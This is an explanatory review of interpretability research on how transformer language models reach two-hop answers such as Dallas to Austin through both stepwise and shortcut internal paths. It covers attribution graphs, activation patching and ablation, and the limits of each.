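# Shortcut and stepwise paths to the same answer inside language models

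## What does it mean for two paths to produce one answer?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such a network arrives at a prediction, by examining and altering the numbers inside it. Researchers in this field have repeatedly found more than one internal route to the same next word. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can reach "Austin" by way of Texas, much as a person would, or more or less directly from "Dallas". Both routes can be active in the same prediction. They run before the model produces any of its answer, so they are different from the written-out reasoning that many current systems produce.

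### How a transformer scores the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads that operate in parallel and move information from one token position to another, so the vector at the word "is" can include information about "Dallas" from a few words back. The MLP block processes each position separately using many artificial neurons, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.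 The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. One complete run from the prompt to these probabilities is a forward pass.

The layers do not replace each other's results. Each attention head and each MLP block takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to another goes through it. Leaving aside some normalisation steps, the vector at the end is

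final vector = token vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

The logit of a candidate word is the dot product of this final vector with a fixed vector that belongs to the word (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs, the logit is also a sum, with one contribution per component. If a head in one layer adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and an MLP block in another layer adds 1.5, the logit rises by 3.5, even if the two components work independently. Two routes can therefore support the same word, and the architecture does not force the model to choose between them.

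Elhage and colleagues showed this most clearly in very small models with one layer of attention and no MLP blocks. They expanded the equation for the whole model into a sum in which each term is one path from the input to the output scores. One path skips the heads and goes straight from the current token to the output. It can only capture which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining path runs through a single head and brings in an earlier token. Larger models cannot be separated into paths so neatly, because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly, so two inputs that arrive together can have an effect that neither has alone.

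Even the simple sum needs some care, because the normalisation before the final scoring rescales the vector according to its overall size, so a component's contribution depends somewhat on everything else in the stream. Later layers also take the stream as input, so removing one component changes what later components add. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, goes further and argues that additive updates are interesting but weaker than the linearity researchers often claim. In practice, one can split up the score of a finished forward pass fairly well, but deleting a component won't necessarily lower the score by exactly its share.

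The split also works only for logits, because the softmax is exponential. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. For example, it raises a probability of 0.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 88 per cent. A path can therefore look negligible or decisive on the probability scale while adding the same amount to the logit.

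### The Dallas question

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, one whose answer chains two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. It has the form g(f(x)), where x is Dallas, f is "the state containing" and g is "the capital of". The middle term f(x), here Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) call it the bridge entity in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* Their running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

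A stepwise path through the network computes the bridge entity, Texas, and then uses it. Some activity in the middle layers represents Texas, and later components combine it with the request for a capital. A shortcut path leads from the input to the answer without passing through Texas. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, make the same distinction, using the terms "compositional" and "direct" or "idiomatic". On this question both paths yield "Austin", so nobody can tell them apart from the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on that one prompt, and found both two-step reasoning through Texas and a shortcut.

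Which path a model relies on matters in practice, for example when editing facts. Yang and colleagues note that if a model recalls a compound fact whole, correcting one of the simple facts underneath it will leave the compound fact unchanged. A model can also know the simple facts without having a working stepwise path. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly.

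### Three ways for paths to coexist

The phrase "multiple paths" covers three situations that discussions of the subject often run together.

In the Dallas case, the route through Texas and the direct route both lead to the whole answer on the same input, and each raises the score of "Austin". Such parallel paths can combine in different ways, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes with terms from electronics. At an OR gate, either path is enough for the full effect, which disappears only when both are removed. At an ADDER gate, each path supplies a share, so removing one reduces the effect without eliminating it. At an AND gate, the effect needs every incoming path. The paths to "Austin" could meet at an OR gate or an ADDER gate, but only an ADDER gate gives each a well-defined share.

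Complementary paths each supply a different part of the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical study that draws on many interpretability results, cites the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Neither path arrives at 95 alone. To illustrate how they combine with made-up numbers, suppose the estimating path adds 3 points to every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path adds 3 points to every number that ends in 5. Then 95 receives 6 points and no other number receives more than 3. Although the scores are simply added, the result is like that of an AND gate, because the model needs both paths to single out one number. It therefore makes little sense to ask which path is the model's real method.

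A model may also use alternating paths, taking one path on some inputs and another on others. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested Meta's Llama 3 models on two-hop tasks, with ten worked examples before each query. One task asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, as in "bogus", "authentic", "auténtico". In the 3-billion-parameter model, they could detect the English antonym in the middle layers before the Spanish word appeared. Another task asked for the birth year of a film's director, as in *Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942. There they detected no trace of the director on the way to the correct year. Both tasks have the form g(f(x)), but the same model seems to handle them differently.

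These situations get confused partly because researchers average over prompts. If a model solves fifty prompts stepwise and fifty by shortcut, the average looks the same as if both paths had contributed equally to every prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows more generally that pooling examples can mix several mechanisms into one reported mechanism. The paper instead groups the examples first and searches within each group. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this revealed an asymmetry that pooling would have hidden. The components found for problems with three operands also handled problems with two, while those found for two operands handled only their own group.

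### Algorithm, heuristic and memorisation

Other terms describe what a single path does. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. A heuristic is a rule that narrows down or guesses the answer and works on only some inputs. Memorisation stores particular answers for particular inputs, so it does not help with inputs absent from training. Researchers use these terms rather loosely. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish a "robust and general procedure" from both a "fragile heuristic" and memorised facts, but they treat soundness as a matter of degree.

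The standard example of the difference between memorisation and an algorithm is a small network trained on modular addition (addition that starts over at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do). At first the network seemed only to have stored its training examples, but after much longer training its accuracy on unseen examples rose sharply. Other researchers later examined the trained network's internal computations and found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles, which made the sum return to zero automatically. One circle did not mark the answer sharply enough, so the network used several, turning at different speeds, and their errors cancelled out. This procedure works for every pair of numbers in the domain, including pairs that never occurred in training.

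A stepwise path can rely on memorised facts and a shortcut can generalise, so the distinction between the two paths does not match the one between algorithms and memorisation. In the Dallas case, each hop on the stepwise path is a memorised fact. The general part is the way the path joins the facts, which would work equally well for Oakland, California and Sacramento. Khandelwal and Pavlick found shortcuts mostly on tasks where one fixed shift in the space of word vectors carries inputs to their answers, and such a shift can apply to many inputs. Whether a rule is reliable or only a heuristic also depends on the task. Adding the final digits always gives the last digit of a sum, but it is only a heuristic for finding the sum itself.

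### Patching, ablation and the logit lens

Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity on one prompt with activity from another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activity from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the vector at one layer and position replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the swap matters. Copying activity from a prompt that produces the answer into one that does not shows what is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way shows what is necessary to maintain it. Where either of two paths is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), the necessity test finds neither, because the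 other path still produces it. Path patching, a finer variant, replaces only the signal from one component to another. It can therefore distinguish a component that acts on the output directly from one that acts through an intermediary, which a test for shortcuts must do. No version reveals anything about parts of the network that treat the two prompts alike. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal the components that make the answer a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed experimentally that results can change with the choice of measure and with how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

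Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If performance drops, the model depended on the component for those inputs. The drop does not show what the component contributed, because its output may have held several kinds of information at once, such as the language of the prompt and the landmark it mentions. Part of the drop may also come from setting the output to zero, which can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret, because other components can compensate. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, certain attention heads copy the right name when the model completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If a researcher ablates one of them, backup heads that normally do little begin to supply the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such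 backups make up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the ablation shows only the remaining 0.3. A path can therefore look minor in an ablation and still carry much of the answer on an ordinary run.

The logit lens scores the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final vector, showing which words already score highest at that point. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that the stream is a running sum and the step from the stream to the logits is approximately linear. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the lens to detect the English antonym midway through the network. Applying the same idea to the output of a single head or neuron is called direct logit attribution. The lens picks up only content that is already in the format of output words, so failing to find the film director is weaker evidence than finding the antonym. A visible word may also play no part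 in the answer, so Khandelwal and Pavlick ran separate interventions. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a different problem with direct logit attribution in a four-layer model. Later components there erase some of what earlier ones wrote, so an early contribution can look large although little of it survives to the end.

### How one path comes to stand for the whole

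The question of several paths grew out of how researchers search for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. Researchers usually treat the network as a graph, cut as many connections as they can while the model still performs the task, and report what remains. Chen, Yang and colleagues explain how this loses paths. If two duplicate paths meet at an OR gate, where either one is enough, the search can cut one without hurting performance, and it does so because it favors small circuits. Most methods also rely on the necessity test, which cannot recover an OR gate in full. Researchers then report the remaining path as the way the model does the task.

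Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested the assumption that a single mechanism produces the answer. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could handle John-and-Mary prompts, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each just under 4 per cent of the total, and shared only 96. Each picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The researchers distinguish these circuits from backup heads, which take over only after damage, and conclude that the alternatives coexist in normal operation.

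Their own figures allow a more cautious reading. When they removed the connections of one circuit and kept everything else, the model picked the right name about 46 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss, although more than nine-tenths of the other circuit was still in place. Two spare copies feeding an OR gate would not behave like that. The experiment does show that finding a sufficient circuit doesn't prove that it is the only one, or that the model uses it on an ordinary run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) leaves open whether the same holds for circuits built from interpretable features, the kind that attribution graphs display.

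Researchers who stop after finding one path can misread how a model answers two-hop questions. Finding only the direct link from Dallas to Austin would suggest that the model had merely memorised the answer, while finding only the path through Texas, the bridge entity, would suggest that it always reasons in steps. Yang and colleagues noted that earlier circuit studies had mostly looked for the most salient path. They instead asked whether a path through the bridge entity operates at all, even where it does not dominate the prediction, and on how many prompts.

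## How does a model find the capital of the state containing Dallas?

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The researchers therefore built a substitute for the model out of more readable parts, traced the calculation there, and tested their findings on the original model.

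### A readable substitute for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method behind the Dallas study. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of those blocks. The transcoder's units are its features, and its training penalises it for having many of them active at once. As a result, a single feature often stands for something recognisable, such as the word "capital" or the state of Texas. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

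reconstructed MLP output at layer L = sum, over all layers up to L, of (feature activity at that layer × those features' output weights for layer L).

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The reconstruction is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, the two versions had the same most likely next token for about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

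To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that apply to that prompt alone. They take the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each head draws from each earlier position) and the normalisation scaling factors from an ordinary run of the model and hold both fixed. They also add error nodes, which supply the remaining difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same logits as the model on that prompt, but it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and can be wrong further away. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so their size indicates how much of the computation the explanation leaves out.

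Holding attention fixed also makes the direct effects between features linear. One feature's effect on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. A feature's total input is the sum of these effects, and the feature becomes active only if that total exceeds a threshold. In an attribution graph, each active feature is a node and each effect is an edge. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the candidate next tokens.

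Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, leaving hundreds, and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. A researcher then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". The team grouped the features by hand because none of the automated methods they tried met all their needs.

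The labels simplify a good deal. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's law and government, which hardly matters for this prompt.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

In the finished graph, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features that stand for Texas. Features for "capital" separately activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which raises the scores of capital cities in general. Both groups then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through a later group, "say Austin", which promotes that one word.

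This is the stepwise path, with Texas as the bridge entity. The two groups together narrow the answer to Austin, since Texas alone would also fit Houston and a capital alone could be Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the late features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features. A direct edge in these graphs covers any route that passes through no other feature, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. The model makes its prediction at "is", which comes after "Dallas" in the prompt, so at least one attention head must carry the signal between the two positions. The direct connection might only reflect how often the two cities appear together in text, but a graph of one forward pass cannot show where an association came from.

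The transcoder may exaggerate the link. An edge from a cross-layer feature adds up everything the feature writes at the layers in between, which Lindsey and colleagues say makes long-range connections much more prominent than they would be with features that write to a single layer. Several successive MLP blocks in the real model could therefore appear in the graph as one jump. The direct edge shows that part of the substitute's support for "Austin" does not depend on a Texas feature, which is slightly weaker than showing the same for the model itself.

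The researchers also noticed a feature late in the model that typically becomes active just before the word "Austin" and lowers that word's score. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role.

### The feedforward loop

Lindsey and colleagues compare the Dallas connections to a coherent feedforward loop, a pattern from the systems biologist Uri Alon's classification of biological networks. In such a loop, one element activates a second, and both activate a third. For example, one gene might switch on another, and the products of both might switch on a third. The loop is coherent when the direct and indirect routes push in the same direction. The Dallas loop would be incoherent if the Dallas features suppressed "Austin" directly while promoting it through Texas. The graph contains a second coherent loop, in which the Texas features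 raise "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" group.

The model's network has the same shape as the gene loop, but it doesn't share all of the loop's behavior. In a cell, the indirect route takes longer because the middle gene's product has to build up first. If the third gene needs both inputs, the loop can therefore ignore a brief signal and respond only to a lasting one. A forward pass computes each layer once, so a signal cannot be brief or lasting in this sense.

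In both settings, though, the effect of the loop depends on whether its inputs combine like an OR, an ADDER or an AND gate, which the shape alone does not determine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 4 points from Texas, 3 from "say a capital" and 2 directly from Dallas, and that it needs at least 6 to become active. With all three inputs the total is 9. Without the direct link it is 7, and the feature is still active, though more weakly. Without Texas it is 5, and the feature is inactive despite the 2 points from the shortcut. If the threshold were 4, the shortcut and "say a capital" would be enough to keep the feature active without Texas, even though the diagram would be the same.

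Researchers can now search attribution graphs for such patterns automatically, using a motif analysis tool by Michael J. Kenney. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, a post on the blog of the interpretability website Neuronpedia. The tool could show how common feedforward loops are across prompts, but counting the loops would not measure how strong their direct links are.

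### Inhibiting features and swapping states

Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing the original model's activity. They first inhibited each group of features in turn by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. They had fixed the labels and groups before they measured any effects.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the "say Austin" features after them, but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features, but left the Texas features largely unaffected. With the Dallas features inhibited, the model named other state capitals. With the "say a capital" features inhibited, it gave completions that were not capitals.

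These results are good evidence that the model finds the state and represents the request for a capital in separate branches. They reveal much less about the shortcut. The Dallas features feed both the stepwise path and the shortcut, so inhibiting them weakens both, and the experiment does not show how much of the loss of "Austin" comes from each. Inhibiting "say a capital" leaves the shortcut in place but also lowers the scores of capital cities, including Austin. The shortcut's failure to produce "Austin" under those conditions therefore does not show how much it normally contributes.

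The swap experiment tests the middle step more directly. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and found a graph of the same form, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. In the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas and the researchers had not altered the Dallas features.

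A model that had only memorised the sentence should not respond like this. The later components evidently use whatever the middle group represents, even a state that came from another prompt. The experiment also limits how strong the shortcut can be, since the direct effect of Dallas on "Austin" was too weak to outweigh the altered stepwise path.

That limit is loose because the researchers did more than remove Texas. They pushed its features below zero and added California at a strength they chose, so the shortcut was competing with a signal the model had not produced. When they swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly before the answer changed. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

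Two technical choices limit what these tests can prove. First, the researchers held the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the effects on other features agree with the graph by construction, so only the effects on later features and the final output can show that the graph is wrong. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the output as their most important evidence. Second, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns from the unaltered run, so the model could not redirect its attention in response to a change of state.

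To measure the shortcut, a researcher would have to remove only the direct signal from the Dallas features to the Austin features and leave the Texas features at their normal values. Path patching does something like this for a single connection. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on whole groups of features. This shows that the Texas step matters, but it doesn't measure the size of the direct link. Any estimate of that size also depends on the influence scores that researchers calculate from attribution graphs.

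### Parallel paths on other prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms like those in the Dallas example are "the rule, not the exception", and that almost every prompt they investigated involved several routes to the output.

One of their examples is the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Michael Jordan support "basketball" through a pathway specific to that sport. Features triggered by the word "sport" also support it, through a general pathway for naming sports. Ameisen and colleagues had traced a similar prompt in their 18-layer model, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completed with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence. In that graph, the words "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports, while the Michael Jordan features raised basketball and lowered football.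 When the researchers suppressed either group of features, the score of "basketball" changed a lot but the other group changed comparatively little, which indicates that the two paths work in parallel.

These paths are complementary in the sense of the previous section, because one narrows the answer to sports and the other picks out basketball. They resemble the "Texas" and "capital" branches more than the two routes from Dallas to Austin. The closest match to the Dallas shortcut is in the same graph, where the Michael Jordan features have a direct edge to the "basketball" logit as well as a route through features about basketball.

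Parallel paths can also oppose each other. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, the general pathway again pushed it towards naming a sport, but a second pathway prevailed and made it apologise instead. The second pathway relies on "can't answer" features. These are active by default in conversations with a user, but features for familiar people suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar people, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

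The medical examples are more like the Dallas case because they involve an unstated intermediate step. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, then asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the blood pressure did the most to activate features for pre-eclampsia, which then promoted its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

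The graph was less clear for another medical case, in which a man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the breathlessness and swollen ankles, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also supported the answer but received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. They concluded that it seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some clinically sounder than others.

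The general claim is plausible, but part of it follows from the method. A graph that keeps every effect above some cut-off will nearly always contain more than one route, and many of the routes may be weak. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, keeps the nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the influence on the output and the edges that account for 98 per cent, according to its PyPI page. An edge that contributes very little can therefore survive pruning. The Jordan and pre-eclampsia cases are stronger evidence than the number of routes in a graph, because the researchers changed one path in each and saw the output change.

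### Selected prompts and missing attention

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases existence proofs and say that their tools have biased the sample. Even in these cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas study therefore gives no estimate of how often a stepwise path and a shortcut coexist, and the model may well process the prompts where the method failed differently.

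The largest gap for this question is that the graphs don't explain attention. Because the researchers take the attention patterns as given, a graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they had their 18-layer model complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already in place. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mattered mainly by affecting where the heads attended. In the Dallas prompt, the words "state containing" could have some of their effect in the same way, by making heads attend to a place name. Both routes to "Austin" depend on heads that fetch information from the position of "Dallas", so whatever makes the heads attend there affects both routes, but the graph doesn't show it.

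Each graph also describes only one prompt. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind calls the graphs "execution traces", as opposed to general algorithms. A graph can record the steps a model took from Dallas to Austin, but it cannot directly show how the model stores facts about states and capitals in general. The review also reports that error nodes often take up so much of the graph that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

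### The Dallas graph on open models

Outsiders cannot examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so independent checks have used models whose weights are public. The open-source software makes these checks fairly cheap. It works with models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and a tutorial listed on PyPI reproduces findings from the Haiku study on free cloud hardware.

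The joint review reports a rerun on Gemma-2 2B, which it describes as a relatively weak model, with the reworded prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model first activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and the graph also contained shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Both the stepwise and shortcut paths found in Haiku therefore reappeared in a much smaller model from a different company. One concern is that cross-layer transcoders may exaggerate direct links. The first release of the open-source software used transcoders whose features write to only one layer, so if the Gemma graph came from that version, cross-layer features cannot be the reason for its shortcut.

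Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons instead of a transcoder, which removes the error nodes. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the five highest logits, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups as in the Haiku study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

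Arora and colleagues then tested a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 questions of the same kind. Changing its activity switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". With the second step weakened, the model answered with the bridge entity. This is some of the clearest evidence for the stepwise path, because it comes from the model's own neurons and covers more than one city. However, the questions contain the word "state", which may itself have made a state's name a likely second choice.

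They do not discuss a direct link from Dallas to Austin in their account of the Dallas circuit. This is only weak evidence that no such link exists, because they set out to show that neurons could reproduce the known groups, and they left out more than nine-tenths of the neurons they had traced. One of the two neurons in their "Dallas" group responds to various places in Texas, so it arguably represents the state already. If some of the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar, part of the direct link to "Austin" may carry information about Texas, and the line between the shortcut and the stepwise path would depend partly on how researchers name the groups.

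A newer version of the graph includes some of the missing attention. OpenMOSS, an open-source research group, extended the method with features that represent what attention heads do, and Neuronpedia now offers it for Qwen3-1.7B. For each of these features, the software lists the earlier features that led it to attend from one position to another. Lin and colleagues illustrate the release with a new Dallas graph, but their post does not discuss whether the direct link from Dallas to Austin remains. This kind of graph could also show what makes the heads retrieve "Dallas".

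## What do patching experiments show about two-hop questions in general?

The Dallas experiments altered one prompt at a time, and the neuron test by Arora and colleagues covered 50 questions about capitals. Evidence about two-hop questions in general comes mainly from four 2024 studies, which tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on hundreds to tens of thousands of questions. Two 2025 studies explained more fully why the stepwise path fails and extended the search to tasks such as finding a word's opposite and capitalising it.

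Experiments like these can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a stepwise path exists, meaning that the model represents the bridge entity somewhere and that this representation can affect the answer. Showing that the model uses this path requires evidence that its ordinary answer depends on the bridge entity, which a researcher can get, for instance, by removing the representation. To show that it is the only path, the researcher must also find that removing the representation eliminates all support for the answer.

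### Testing each hop separately

Yang and colleagues built a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The prompts fall into 52 relation types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "president of anthem's country". The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model family Meta released in 2023, on them.

For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity. They took the residual stream at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to read off the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the description so that it no longer picked him out, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). A prompt passes if the original description gives the higher log probability. Changing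 the relation controls for the possibility that the song title alone makes the model recall its singer.

For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt with its predictions after the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂),

where p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities of every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to the words that the other favours. The researchers then nudged the vector at one layer in the direction that raises recall of Stevie Wonder fastest, and checked whether consistency rose or fell. A prompt passes if it rose. The test doesn't require the model to get either answer right.

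A prompt has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. The table shows the results at whichever layer had the highest pass rate.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop: prompts passing, song (or other starting entity) changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop: prompts passing, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop: prompts passing | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| First hop: relation types above 80%, starting entity changed | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
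| First hop: relation types above 80%, relation changed | 21 of 52 | 27 of 52 | 38 of 52 |
| Second hop: relation types above 80% | 10 of 52 | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink with model size in earlier work, although three sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend. Results varied more between relation types than between models. For "president of anthem's country", the second-hop test succeeded on 84, 89 and 82 per cent of prompts in the three models, while other types gave almost no evidence of reasoning in steps.

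A stepwise path needs both hops, and in the 7B model 46 per cent of prompts passed both tests when the researchers changed the starting entity, compared with 25 per cent by chance. If the two results were unrelated, about 45 per cent (0.71 × 0.64) would pass both, so prompts that pass the first test seem hardly more likely than others to pass the second. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types did markedly better. The researchers describe the pathway as operating on more than 80 per cent of the prompts in such types, but their threshold for the combined test was 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8).

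These results are good evidence that a stepwise path exists for many kinds of question, but weaker evidence that the model uses it, because the tests record only the direction of an effect. A path passes whether it adds a hundredth of a point to the right answer's score or determines the answer. Yang and colleagues also looked at one position and one layer at a time, so they regard their figures as a possible lower bound.

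### Where the bridge entity appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the order in which the two hops happen. They wrote 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and first tried to discard those that a model could answer by a shortcut. If the model still outputs "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is", it may be naming a famous spouse. If it does so after "The spouse of Imagine is", it may be relying on a link between the song and the answer. The filter removed about a tenth of the queries.

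For each of six models, they then compared two groups of several hundred queries. In one group, the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong.

To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, a method that makes the model describe one of its own vectors in words. The researcher takes the vector at the end of "Imagine" from some layer and substitutes it for a placeholder at the end of a different prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model goes on to write about John Lennon, the vector encoded Lennon in a form the model could use.

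Among queries the model answered correctly, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the position corresponding to the end of "Imagine" in 46 to 75 per cent, depending on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, first appeared there at layer 8 on average. The final answer first appeared at the last token of the prompt around layer 17. The bridge entity also appeared before the answer in the other models.

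The order fits a stepwise path, but the presence of the bridge entity is a surprisingly poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 46 per cent of the correctly answered queries and 46 per cent of the failed ones. So a model can evidently work out who performed "Imagine" and still fail to name his wife.

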